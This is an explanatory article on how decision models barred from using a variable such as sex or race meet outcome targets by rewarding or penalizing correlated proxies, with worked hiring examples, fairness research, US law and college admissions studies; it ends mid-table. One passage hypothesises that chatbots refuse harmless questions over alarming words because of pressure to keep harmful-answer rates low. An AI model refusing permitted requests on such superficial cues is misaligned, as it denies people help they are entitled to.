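# How models come to reward and penalize proxies when a variable is hidden but outcomes are constrained

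## The pattern and a small worked example

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place on a course, which comments a platform removes, and which questions a chatbot declines. Each model turns the visible facts about a case, called its *features*, into a decision. Designers often place two requirements on such a model. It must decide without a particular fact, such as an applicant's sex or a user's reason for asking a question. Its decisions, taken together, must also meet a condition that depends on that same fact, such as equal hiring rates for women and men, or few answers to people who intend harm.

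A model that is not given a variable can often still meet a constraint on outcomes, but only by using other features correlated with that variable. If women have long hair more often than men, a hiring model that is not given applicants' sex can select more women by favoring long hair. A well-qualified woman with short hair may then lose a job offer because of a policy meant to help women. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrates this effect in a simulation with hair length and work experience, and later work has proved general versions of it.

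### Definitions and conditions

An *outcome target* is a requirement on the model's decisions in aggregate. A *hidden variable*, written Z, is a fact that matters to that requirement but that the model cannot observe when it decides. A *proxy* is a visible feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about Z. A first name on a résumé is a single-feature proxy for gender, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example of a combination. A *proxy penalty* is the loss to a case when its visible features suggest one value of Z, and a *proxy bonus* is the matching gain. A *blind rule* is a decision rule that is not allowed to use Z as an input, and an *aware rule* is one that is.

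The pattern arises under three conditions. First, the target depends on Z, and the rule a designer would otherwise choose misses it. Second, the rule cannot use Z as an input. Third, the visible features partly reveal Z. If women and men in an applicant pool had equal experience, hiring on experience alone would already give equal rates, and nothing would push the model to use hair. If the features carried no information about Z, the model could equalize the rates only trivially, such as by accepting everybody or nobody, as Lipton and colleagues point out. If the features fully determined Z, a flexible enough model could reconstruct it and make the same decisions as a rule that uses Z. Proxy penalties that reshuffle people within a group arise when the features reveal Z only in part.

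Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the reshuffling is unavoidable for numerical predictions such as salaries. Suppose the most accurate prediction from the visible features has different distributions in different groups, and no combination of visible features determines a person's group. Then every blind rule that gives all groups the same distribution of predictions violates the *within-group order*, the ranking of one group's members by merit. It gives at least one stronger candidate a score no higher than that of a weaker candidate from the same group. The theorem does not determine how many people this affects or how badly, since that depends on the numbers.

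### One hundred applicants

A firm has 100 applicants, 50 women and 50 men. Twenty of the women and 30 of the men have experience. Eighty percent of the women and 20% of the men have long hair, whether or not they have experience. The firm must hire 25 women and 25 men, and wants as many experienced hires as possible. It may use experience and hair length to choose applicants, but not sex.

Such a rule can separate the applicants into only four kinds. The table shows the makeup of each kind and the best blind rule's choices.

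| Visible profile | Women | Men | Total | Hires | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, long hair | 16 | 6 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| Experienced, short hair | 4 | 24 | 28 | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| Inexperienced, long hair | 24 | 4 | 28 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Inexperienced, short hair | 6 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The rule cannot distinguish between people in the same row, so it must choose among them at random. The split between women and men in the last two columns is therefore an average.

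No blind rule does better, because meeting the target requires at least seven swaps. Without the target, the firm would hire all 50 experienced applicants, 20 women and 30 men, which is five women too few. Each inexperienced person it adds must replace an experienced one, so it should choose the swaps that add the most women. The firm should drop experienced, short-haired applicants, since only 4 of those 28 (one in seven) are women. It should replace them with inexperienced, long-haired applicants, of whom 24 of 28 (six in seven) are women. Each of these swaps adds 6/7 − 1/7 = 5/7 of a woman on average, and no other swap adds more. Adding five women therefore takes seven swaps, which leaves the firm with 43 experienced hires.

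Hair length is irrelevant to the job, but it now affects every applicant's chances. An experienced applicant is certain to get a job with long hair and has a 75% chance with short hair. For an inexperienced applicant, the chances are 25% and zero. The proxy penalty for short hair is thus 25 percentage points at either level of experience. On average, one experienced short-haired woman loses a job she would have had without the target, and one inexperienced long-haired man gains one. Women as a group still gain, with 25 jobs instead of 20, because six inexperienced long-haired women also gain jobs.

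An aware rule can swap an experienced man for an inexperienced woman. Each swap raises the number of women by one, so five are enough. The firm hires all 20 experienced women, five inexperienced women, 25 of the 30 experienced men and no inexperienced men, which makes 45 experienced hires. The blind rule gives up seven experienced hires, so five of those losses are due to the target and the other two to the rule being blind to gender.

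How much blindness costs depends on how well hair predicts sex. The same calculation with other hair-length figures gives these averages:

| Long hair among women / men | Experienced hires | Experienced women rejected | Inexperienced men hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% / 40% | 37 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% / 20% | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% / 0% | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, hair carries no information about sex, so the firm can reach 25 women only by taking half of the experienced applicants and half of the inexperienced ones, which amounts to a lottery. In the bottom row, hair identifies sex exactly, so the blind rule coincides with the aware one. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) describes the same continuum in general terms: adding a noisy indicator of group membership to the visible features gradually moves the problem from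 the blind setting to the aware one.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes removing strong proxies from a model's inputs as a popular fairness measure. But in the middle rows, when the proxy is weaker and the target stays fixed, the firm rejects more women with experience because it needs more swaps to find each additional woman.

Hair length is a deliberately artificial proxy. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe a more realistic one in computer science graduate admissions, where an applicant's subfield correlates with gender. A rule that cannot use gender but must equalize admissions can favor a subfield that more women choose, such as human–computer interaction, and so penalize the women who apply in machine learning.

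### Deleting a variable without setting a target

A firm could also remove sex from its application forms and place no constraint on its hiring totals. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness*. In the example, the firm would then hire the 50 experienced applicants and give hair no weight.

Plain deletion causes trouble when a model learns from biased decisions. Suppose the firm's managers used to mark women down, and the firm trains a model to imitate them. The model isn't given applicants' sex, but long-haired applicants did worse in the old records, so it learns to mark down long hair. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes the same point about where people live, which can stand in for ethnicity when the résumé omits it.

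Both routes lead a model to act on a proxy, but in opposite directions. In this firm, inherited bias penalizes long hair and the hiring target penalizes short hair. Replacing the managers' old verdicts with records of job performance could stop inherited bias from making the model use hair. It would not help with a hiring target, because the best blind rule used hair even though the 100 applicants' records contained no bias.

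Deleting a variable can do damage even when the records are accurate and there is no target. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a hypothetical bank whose customers have a trait that signals a good borrower in one group and a bad borrower in the other. If the bank knows each customer's group, it can interpret the trait correctly and lends to half of each group. If it has to ignore group membership, it can't separate good borrowers from bad ones, and lending becomes too risky, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off. The harm comes from missing information, since nothing in the bank's instructions rewards a proxy for group membership.

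### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and demographic parity

Discrimination law is much of the reason that models have to make decisions without seeing protected attributes, such as race or sex. In US law, *disparate treatment* means deciding by a protected attribute or by an intended stand-in for one. Lipton and colleagues give literacy tests for voters as an example of a stand-in. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from refusing to hire people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

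*Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that has unjustified unequal effects, whatever the employer intended. The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Chief Justice Burger wrote that both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white ones, and that neither had been shown to relate to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the requirements, and in 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if this defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects.

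Researchers use a statistical criterion called *demographic parity*, which requires that groups receive the favorable decision at the same rate. A looser version, the *p-% rule*, requires the disadvantaged group's rate to be at least p percent of the other group's. If the firm had hired only on experience, it would have hired 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of about 67%. That fails demographic parity, but it does not establish unlawful disparate impact, since the firm could defend experience as job-related, a defense the parity formula does not include. Title VII also does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance, so the 25–25 split is assumed for the example rather than required by law.

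The aware rule also has legal problems. The statute bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, and choosing an inexperienced woman over an experienced man because of her sex conflicts with the ban on disparate treatment. In US hiring, the aware rule is best treated as a benchmark for measuring how much worse the blind rule performs.

Disparate-impact liability is itself under challenge. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, concludes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, liability for effects alone pushes employers to decide by race to avoid lawsuits. Djuric (2026) notes in *US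 federal* that the opinion is not binding and cannot shield employers from liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, was reportedly already ending its disparate-impact investigations when Smith (2025) pointed out in *Compliance Roundup* that the statute had not changed. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission's proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

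### Three ways a variable can be hidden

Sometimes a rule removes Z. The employer knows each applicant's sex, or could easily ask, but law or policy keeps it out of the decision. Whoever made that rule could reverse it.

Sometimes developers use Z in training but withhold it at decision time, a method Lipton and colleagues call a *disparate learning process*. The training program uses the sex of every past applicant to adjust the model until the hiring rates are nearly even, but the finished model takes only the other features. A blind rule can weigh hair so exactly because sex helped to set the weights, although it is no longer an input. This method also gives developers a reason to add features that predict sex and have nothing to do with the job, because these make the target easier to reach.

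It is doubtful that such a method avoids disparate treatment, although its appeal is that it seems to do so while evening out the results. Lipton and colleagues argue that when the other features fully encode Z, the resulting model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses Z openly. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even race-neutral measures as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to change the racial balance.

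Sometimes Z is absent from the input by nature. A person who asks a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may want to stay safe or to hurt somebody, and the same words fit both purposes. No change of policy would put the purpose into the text. Developers can still label training requests as harmful or harmless and train the model to answer few of the harmful ones, but this target depends on a purpose the model cannot read. An aware rule is therefore not possible here, and the model can use only better or worse evidence about what the user wants.

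Proofs and direct demonstrations support the pattern for hiring and similar decisions, but it is a hypothesis for language models, the systems behind chatbots. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question because of an alarming word, the refusal may result from pressure to keep the rate of harmful answers low, just as the firm's use of a proxy resulted from its target of 25 women. The chatbot may also simply have misunderstood the question. The language-model cases will test how far the pattern extends, and each needs evidence that pressure from a target caused the model to put weight on the proxy.

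## Hiring and admissions models trained to equalize outcomes without seeing gender

The firm with 100 applicants could find its best blind rule by counting, but an employer or university with thousands of applicants and dozens of features uses a training algorithm to find one. One common choice is a disparate learning process, which uses sex in training but not at decision time. An exact formula gives the best rule that such a process could find, and experiments with one well-known version have identified applicants whom it disadvantages.

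### Training with gender and deciding without it

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, designed that version. It builds on standard methods such as logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds an applicant's weighted features into a score, and accepts applicants whose score is above zero. Ordinary training picks the weights that best reproduce past decisions. Zafar and colleagues add a condition: in the training data, the scores must have little or no covariance with sex. The program minimizes its prediction error subject to

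|(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ| ≤ t

Here sᵢ is the score of applicant i, zᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, z̄ is the share of women among the N applicants, and t is a small number the developer chooses. The covariance is zero exactly when women and men have the same average score. The finished model consists only of weights on features other than gender.

The developer's real target is usually a ratio of acceptance rates, such as the p-% rule. That ratio changes only when a decision switches between rejection and acceptance, which makes it very hard to build into training. Covariance responds to every small change in the weights and keeps the problem convex, so the program can reliably find the best weights. Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with a higher p-% figure in two datasets, one of census records for about 45,000 people and one of about 41,000 bank customers. They had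 no formula connecting the two measures.

Training a model to give men and women the same average score can put weight on hair without changing who is hired. In the group of 100 applicants, experience is more common among the men (60% against 40%), and long hair among the women (80% against 20%). Giving long hair one-third the weight of experience therefore makes the average scores equal. But inexperienced applicants with long hair still score below every experienced applicant, so the firm still hires the 50 experienced applicants, 20 women and 30 men. For the firm to hire 25 women, the weight on hair has to be much higher.

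### The best blind rule

To work out how much weight a proxy should get, let η(x) be the expected merit of applicants with visible features x, for instance the probability that they would do the job well, and let c be the bar they have to clear. Let g(x) be 1 if the employer's rule accepts applicants with features x and 0 if it rejects them. The employer wants to maximize the average of g(x)(η(x) − c), which counts how far each accepted applicant's expected merit is above the bar. Without a target, the employer does this by accepting everyone whose η(x) is at least c.

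Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates for group 1 and group 2, which make up shares p1 and p2 of the applicants. A blind rule treats everybody with the same features alike, so its effect on each group depends on how likely people with those features are to belong to it. Group 1's acceptance rate is the average of g(x)P(Z=1|x)/p1 over all applicants, and group 2's rate has the same form. The gap between the rates is therefore the average of g(x)Δ(x), where

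Δ(x) = P(Z=1|x)/p1 − P(Z=2|x)/p2

This quantity is positive when applicants with features x are more likely to belong to group 1 than applicants overall, and negative when they are less likely to.

The last step is to put a price, λ, on the gap. (In optimization, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.) The employer now maximizes the average of g(x)[η(x) − c − λΔ(x)]. Each combination of features contributes to this average separately, so the best choice is to accept wherever the bracket is positive and reject wherever it is negative:

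accept when η(x) − c − λΔ(x) ≥ 0

The employer sets λ at the value that closes the gap. When the bracket is zero, accepting and rejecting are equally good, and the employer may need a lottery to close the gap exactly. No other blind rule with equal rates can do better. For any such rule, the λ term averages to zero, so its total merit above the bar equals the average of the bracket, which the formula already maximizes.

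Menon and Williamson (2017) derived an equivalent formula in *The cost of fairness in classification*. Divol and Gaucher proved the version with Δ(x), extending an earlier result by Gaucher and other coauthors.

In the 100-applicant example, let group 1 be the women. Expected merit is 1 with experience and 0 without it, and the cutoff that fills exactly 50 places is c = 1/2. The constraint multiplier is λ = −7/20, which is negative because the target requires a higher rate for group 1.

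| Visible profile | Share of women | Δ(x) | Merit minus bar | Adjustment, −λΔ(x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, long hair | 73% | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.32 | +0.82 |
| Experienced, short hair | 14% | −1.43 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Inexperienced, long hair | 86% | 1.43 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Inexperienced, short hair | 27% | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.82 |

The firm hires everyone in the first row and nobody in the last. The two middle rows tie at zero, so the best blind rule fills the remaining places from them by lottery.

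Long hair is worth 0.82 points at either level of experience. Experience is also worth 0.82 points, although it adds a full point of merit, because experienced applicants are more often men and the rule penalizes experience as a proxy for sex. If the firm estimated sex from hair alone, ignoring experience, λ would be −5/12 and hair would add or subtract exactly 0.5 points for everyone, but the firm would make the same hires.

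The size of λ is the number of experienced hires the firm gave up for each percentage point of the gap it closed. Before the target, the women's hiring rate was 20 points below the men's. Closing that gap meant seven fewer experienced hires, or 0.35 per point. With an aware rule, it meant five fewer, or 0.25 per point.

To apply Menon and Williamson's formula, developers train one model to predict merit and another to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features, then combine the two. They can change λ later without retraining either model. The best blind hiring model built this way includes a gender classifier, even though the employer never asks an applicant's gender. Zafar and colleagues' method has no separate classifier, but its constraint also gives weight to features that differ between women and men.

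### Hair length and graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues tested Zafar and colleagues' method, using its original code, on 2,000 simulated job applicants. They trained the model on 70% of the applicants and tested it on the rest. On average, women had about 5 years of experience and men about 11, and women's hair was more than twice as long. Past hiring depended only on experience, and an applicant with roughly ten years had an even chance of being hired, so employers had hired far more men.

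The trained model nearly equalized the hiring rates by favoring long hair, with women hired at 105% of the men's rate. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, because their hair was short. It also hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have earned them the job.

Lipton and colleagues then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program at a large US university, collected over 11 years. The features included country of origin, fields of interest and scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test. Faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above or below the bar. Women and men were admitted at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created a gap by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. They trained the models on half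 the applicants and tested them on the other half.

The remaining features were weak predictors of gender. A model trained to predict gender from them reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "likely female" score than a randomly chosen man. The little information the features held about gender came from differences in gender balance across countries and fields of interest.

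This was still enough for the fairness constraint to change which applicants near the admission cutoff were admitted, based on how typical of women their other features were. Of the 43 people it moved from admission to rejection, 5 were women, all with features more typical of male applicants. Many of the people it moved from rejection to admission were men with features more typical of women.

Five of the 43 people moved to rejection were women, which shows that the harm occurs but is a poor basis for estimating how common it is. The other 38 were men, so the constraint mostly did what its designers intended. The bias was also artificial. The researchers had marked down admitted women at random, whereas a real committee might be harder on women in some fields than in others.

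Lipton and colleagues also compared the blind model with an aware one that used a separate cutoff for each gender:

| Model | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No fairness target | 71.4% |
| Blind, method of Zafar and colleagues | 77.6% |
| Separate cutoffs, same accuracy as the blind model | 78.3% |
| Separate cutoffs, less than 1% lower accuracy | about 100% |

At equal accuracy, separate cutoffs have an advantage of only 0.7 points, which is too small to matter much. The difference in the last row is larger, because the blind method could reach at most 77.6% on these data. Blindness alone does not explain that ceiling, since Divol and Gaucher prove that, when there are no ties, some value of λ always equalizes the rates of a blind rule, though with features this uninformative it could lose a lot of accuracy. The method of Zafar and colleagues stopped short of equal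 rates because it fits a simple weighted score and controls covariance instead of the rates themselves.

### Why separate cutoffs give the best result

The formula for the blind rule also covers the aware rule. If the features include sex, P(Z=1|x) is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so Δ(x) is 1/p1 for women and −1/p2 for men. The rule therefore sets one merit cutoff for women, c + λ/p1, and another for men, c − λ/p2. The 2026 paper *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* uses the same kind of cutoffs and lets them depend on how large a gap the designer will tolerate.

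The best admissions rule that can see gender ranks applicants by expected merit within each sex. Suppose a university admits 30% of the women who apply, and one woman it admits has lower expected merit than one it rejects. Swapping the two raises the total expected merit of the class without changing the admission rate of either sex. The university can repeat this until it admits the top 30% of women by expected merit, and it can do the same for men. Lipton and colleagues prove the result for equal admission rates, the p-% rule and a cap on the gap between the rates. It also holds if the university promises that no woman who would have been admitted without the target will lose her place.

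A blind rule can't make this swap between two women because gender isn't one of its inputs. It can only exchange everyone who has one set of features for everyone who has another. Those groups contain women and men in different proportions, so the exchange changes the rates at which women and men are selected.

Generali Lince and colleagues report that guessing each applicant's sex and then applying two cutoffs generally fails to produce parity. In the 100-applicant example, the best guess is that the 50 long-haired applicants are women and the 50 short-haired ones are men. The firm would hire 25 from each set, taking all 22 experienced long-haired applicants and 3 inexperienced ones, along with 25 of the 28 experienced short-haired ones. It would hire about 22 women and 28 men on average, because this method equalizes hiring rates by hair length rather than by sex. The best blind rule instead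 uses the probability that an applicant is a woman, with λ set to suit the actual groups of women and men.

Lipton and colleagues repeated their comparison on five public datasets, this time without adding any bias. The figures are p-% ratios, where 100% means equal rates.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | No target | Blind | Separate cutoffs at the blind model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
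| Income | Gender | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | Gender | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Separate cutoffs did better on every dataset except bank marketing, where both methods reached parity. But the blind results vary too much to show how much blindness itself worsens performance. On the credit data, the constrained model was less accurate and produced less equal outcomes than the model without a target, which should not happen if training had found the best blind rule. On the income data, it also moved slightly in the wrong direction, although Zafar and colleagues had reached equal rates in training on data from the same census source. Lipton and colleagues describe the blind method as an approximation without accuracy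 guarantees and say their aim was not to beat it.

The optimality proof assumes that the decision-maker knows each applicant's true probability of success. Small or unrepresentative datasets make those probabilities hard to estimate. If past reviewers underrated some women more than others, a cutoff based on their judgments will preserve that error.

### Why a blind rule reorders people

Experiments with one method can't show whether a better algorithm would avoid the problem, but Divol and Gaucher settle the question with proofs. The proof of their theorem on numerical predictions, such as salaries, is short.

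If the merit estimates η(x) do not already satisfy demographic parity, a blind prediction f(x) that does satisfy it must break the order of merit within at least one gender. Suppose instead that f(x) has the same distribution for women and men and keeps the order within each group. Among women, a higher η(x) then always goes with a higher f(x), so a fixed conversion gives η(x) from f(x). The same is true among men. The two conversions must be identical, because every set of features occurs among both women and men, and f(x) and η(x) depend only on those features. Since f(x) has the same distribution in both groups, applying the same conversion gives η(x) the same distribution in both groups, which means the original estimates already satisfied demographic parity.

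They also prove that the best blind prediction depends on a person's features only through η(x) and Δ(x). Two applicants with equal expected merit can receive different salary predictions only because one looks more like a woman on paper. Lipton and colleagues had conjectured from simulations that blind models implicitly use the hidden attribute, and this result confirms it for the best blind predictor. Numerical predictions have no formula as simple as the one for hiring. The solution comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

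For accept-or-reject decisions there are two exceptions. The best blind rule might only add people to those it would have accepted without the target, or only remove them. If it does both, it creates what Divol and Gaucher call *envy* within a group. Every set of features includes some women, so some women lose places and others gain them. A woman who loses her place can then point to a lower-rated woman who gained one. With a fixed number of places, as in the 100-applicant firm, every addition requires a removal, so neither exception can apply.

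Raising the standard c can help an individual applicant, because the value of λ that equalizes the rates may change too. Suppose c rises by 0.1 and λ falls by 0.2. An applicant whose Δ(x) is 1 then faces a cutoff of c + λ that is 0.1 lower than before, and might be accepted under the stricter standard after being rejected under the looser one. Divol and Gaucher show how to construct cases where this happens and cases where it doesn't.

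Their results cover two groups and exact parity, and later work relaxes both restrictions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, a 2025 paper, handles several attributes at once, such as sex and race, and allows some gap between groups. The adjustment to each person's cutoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group. Generali Lince and colleagues, who include Divol and Gaucher, keep two groups but allow partial parity in numerical predictions. The best blind prediction still depends only on η(x) and Δ(x). Depending on how the designer measures the gap, the model may partly adjust everyone's prediction, or fully adjust some people's predictions and leave others unchanged.

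Their experiments also suggest that blind models need not perform much worse than aware ones. In one experiment, the new blind method predicted the first-year grades of 20,649 US law students without using race, and came close to the trade-off between accuracy and parity that aware models achieved. Part of the poor performance in the earlier comparisons may therefore have come from the algorithm used.

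### When reordering might be justified

Reordering applicants would help if the original ranking were wrong. Suppose past managers had marked down long-haired applicants of either sex because they associated long hair with women. Long-haired women would then have suffered more than short-haired women, and a bonus for long hair could bring the ranking closer to merit.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, state this condition precisely. If bias has lowered a group's scores without changing the order of its members, setting a different cutoff for each group is enough. Reranking the members makes sense only if the bias affected some of them more than others. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) concludes that if a fairness method reorders a group, the usual assumptions behind the method must be false.

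Neither experiment by Lipton and colleagues meets this condition. Their simulated employers ignored hair, and the bias they added to the admissions records affected admitted women at random. In both experiments, the women who lost places had done nothing to deserve a lower rank, and past unfairness to other women did not explain their lower rank.

Goethals and colleagues also tested whether several other fairness methods reorder people. They trained neural networks on five real datasets and compared the rankings before and after each intervention using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of people and −1 when they disagree on every pair. One method, adversarial debiasing, trains a model to predict the outcome while making it hard for a second model to recover the protected attribute from the predictions. On census income data, its tau was 0.78 among women, so about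 11% of pairs of women changed order. Another method, which first converts the data into a form meant to hide the attribute, produced rankings almost unrelated to the original ones in both groups. Every method that altered the data or the training changed the rankings on every dataset, while separate cutoffs left them unchanged.

These results show that methods other than that of Zafar and colleagues also reorder people. They don't isolate the effect of hiding gender, and some of the change may come from retraining a network. On the census data, adversarial debiasing slightly improved the ranking within both groups, raising the AUC for predicting high income among women from 0.81 to 0.83. The method that scrambled the order lowered it to 0.50, no better than chance.

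### The case for training blind

The main argument for blind training is that the better alternative, setting separate cutoffs for women and men, is often illegal. Zafar and colleagues designed their method for employers who have to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A proof that separate cutoffs are optimal is of little use to an employer who may not set them. For that employer, the fair comparison is between a blind model with a target and one without. In the 100-applicant firm, five more women are hired with the target, although on average one experienced woman loses a job.

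This approach has some legal support. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The ruling still let employers consider how to design a test fairly before giving it. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that disparate learning processes fit this idea well, since the employer sets the rule before judging any applicant. Even so, they and the Office of Legal Counsel object that such a process may still amount to disparate treatment.

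A second argument for studying blind rules is that, even where the law allows aware rules, the decision-maker may not know an applicant's sex or race. Applicants may decline to state it, and a company may have that information for a research sample but not for the people it is deciding about. Divol and Gaucher give this as one reason to study blind rules despite their faults. A decision-maker without this information can either give up on equal outcomes or pursue them through proxies.

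Developers can also limit the damage by using a version of Zafar and colleagues' method that makes the groups as equal as possible while still accepting chosen people from the training data. In tests that protected members of the favored group, the model accepted more people from both groups but was less accurate at any given level of equality. A developer could protect qualified women in the same way. However, the guarantee covers only people in the training data, and an employer with a fixed number of jobs can't accept more people.

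None of these arguments shows that equal rates are the right target. Fazelpour and Lipton object that fairness methods of this kind try to close a gap regardless of its cause, which can make an injustice worse. The gap came from differences in experience in the hair-length simulation and from altered labels in the admissions study. Training applied the same constraint in both cases and produced models that favored applicants who looked female on paper. Correcting the altered labels would have removed the cause of the admissions gap, and women could have benefited without resembling other women.

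## College admissions with a diversity target and no access to race

Economists described proxy penalties in college admissions years before computer scientists proved that they arise in hiring models. In the late 1990s, court rulings and new state rules in Texas, California and Florida stopped public universities from considering race. Many universities still wanted more Black and Hispanic students than they would admit on grades and test scores alone. Their admissions offices faced the same problem as the firm that must hire 25 women without seeing anyone's sex. Race was the hidden variable, and the outcome target was each group's share of places.

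Chan and Eyster (2003), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?*, modeled a college that cares about both the quality and the diversity of its class. If the college may use race, it picks the best-qualified candidates from each group. If it may not, it generally stops picking the best candidates from either group and admits partly at random. This narrows the differences in applicants' chances, which helps any group that a strict ranking underrepresents, but some strong Black applicants lose places to weaker ones. In the model, a ban on using race always reduces diversity and can lower average quality.

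### Shifting weight toward traits that predict race

The college in Chan and Eyster's model sees only one measure of ability. Real applications also include an address, the parents' education and much else that correlates with race. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2003), in *Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, worked out how a college would use this information. It would run one regression to predict academic performance from an applicant's traits, giving each trait a weight β, and another to predict race, giving each trait a weight γ. The best blind rule then gives each trait the weight β + θγ, with θ just high enough to meet the diversity target. This is the general formula for blind rules when both predictions are weighted sums of the traits.

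Fryer and colleagues applied the rule to records of students who entered seven selective US colleges in 1989. They imagined that each college could keep only half of its students and had to maintain the same percentage of Black students. They judged each policy by the average class rank that the first regression predicted for the students kept under it. The figures below are averages across the seven colleges from a revised version, *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006).

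| Policy | Predicted class rank (no target = 100) |
|---|---|
| No racial target | 100 |
| Racial target, college sees race | 98.7 |
| Racial target, college does not see race | 96.2 |
| No racial target, college does not see SAT scores | 96.9 |
| Lottery | 83.6 |

The two versions of the paper describe the loss from not seeing race differently. In 2003, Fryer and colleagues wrote that meeting the target caused four to five times as much loss when the college could not see race. In the revision, which became a journal article in 2008, they wrote that the extra loss from not seeing race is comparable to the loss from ignoring standardized test scores. In the table, meeting the target causes a loss of 1.3 points with race visible and 3.8 points without it, about three times as much.

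Better proxies probably explain most of the drop. In 2003 the simulated colleges could use test scores, high school rank, parents' education and the average income of a student's zip code. The revision added the racial makeup of the zip code and whether a relative had attended the college. At the college that had lost the most from blindness, the total loss fell from 14.7 points to 9.2. In the hair-length example, blindness also caused a smaller loss when hair length predicted sex more accurately.

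At all seven colleges, students from zip codes with more Black residents earned somewhat lower grades than their other traits predicted, so a college with no racial target would count such an address slightly against an applicant. The blind rule counts it in the applicant's favor at every one of them. At one small, elite college, an extra 100 points on the SAT math test raised a student's predicted class rank by almost 8 percentiles but lowered the student's admission score under the blind rule by almost 4 points, because high math scores were more common among students of other races. A Black applicant with a high math score from a mostly white suburb would be at a disadvantage for both the score and the address.

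Students from the zip codes that receive a bonus did worse in college than their test scores predicted. This is evidence against defending the bonus on the grounds that test scores underrate people from those neighborhoods, at least for college grades. However, the data have a large gap because they cover only admitted students who enrolled, so even a lottery among them loses only 16 points. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that the losses in a real applicant pool could be larger or smaller.

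They also argue that race-blind rules weaken the incentive to study. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prepare hard, and the college sees only how qualified each applicant is. Hard workers in both groups then have the same chance of admission, so the gap between the groups' admission rates is one-fifth of the amount by which hard work raises an applicant's chances. If the college will accept a gap of only 2 percentage points, hard work can raise those chances by only 10 points. As the permitted gap shrinks toward zero, so does the reward for effort, and in their model almost nobody prepares hard. A college that sees race can equalize the rates and still reward effort within each group. This result is purely theoretical and assumes that the college has no other traits to use. A college that could favor certain addresses would not have to reduce the reward for studying as much.

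### Why the best blind policy rejects some higher scorers

Chan and Eyster considered only policies under which a higher score never hurts an applicant. Ray and Sethi (2009) dropped that restriction in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action* and proved that the color-blind policy with the highest average score must admit some people while rejecting higher scorers of the same race.

As in the general formula, the best policy adds to each score a bonus proportional to the share of applicants with that score who are Black, then admits everyone whose total is above a bar and rejects everyone below it. Exact ties matter only if that share happens to follow a straight line over some range of scores, which Ray and Sethi rule out, so the college admits either everyone with a given score or no one. If a higher score never hurt an applicant's chances, the policy would be a single cutoff. But the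 only cutoff that fills the class exactly is the one the college would use with no target, and it admits too few Black students. The college must therefore admit applicants in some range of scores below a range that it rejects.

In their numerical example, 40% of applicants are Black and 60% are white. Scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 and averages of 0 for Black applicants and 1.6 for white applicants. The college admits a quarter of all applicants and wants 20% of the class to be Black. The best blind policy admits everyone with a score between 0.07 and 0.30 and everyone above 1.94. These cutoffs correspond to a bonus of about 2.19 points times the Black share at each score, and a bar of about 1.98:

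| Score | Black share of applicants with that score | Score plus bonus | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
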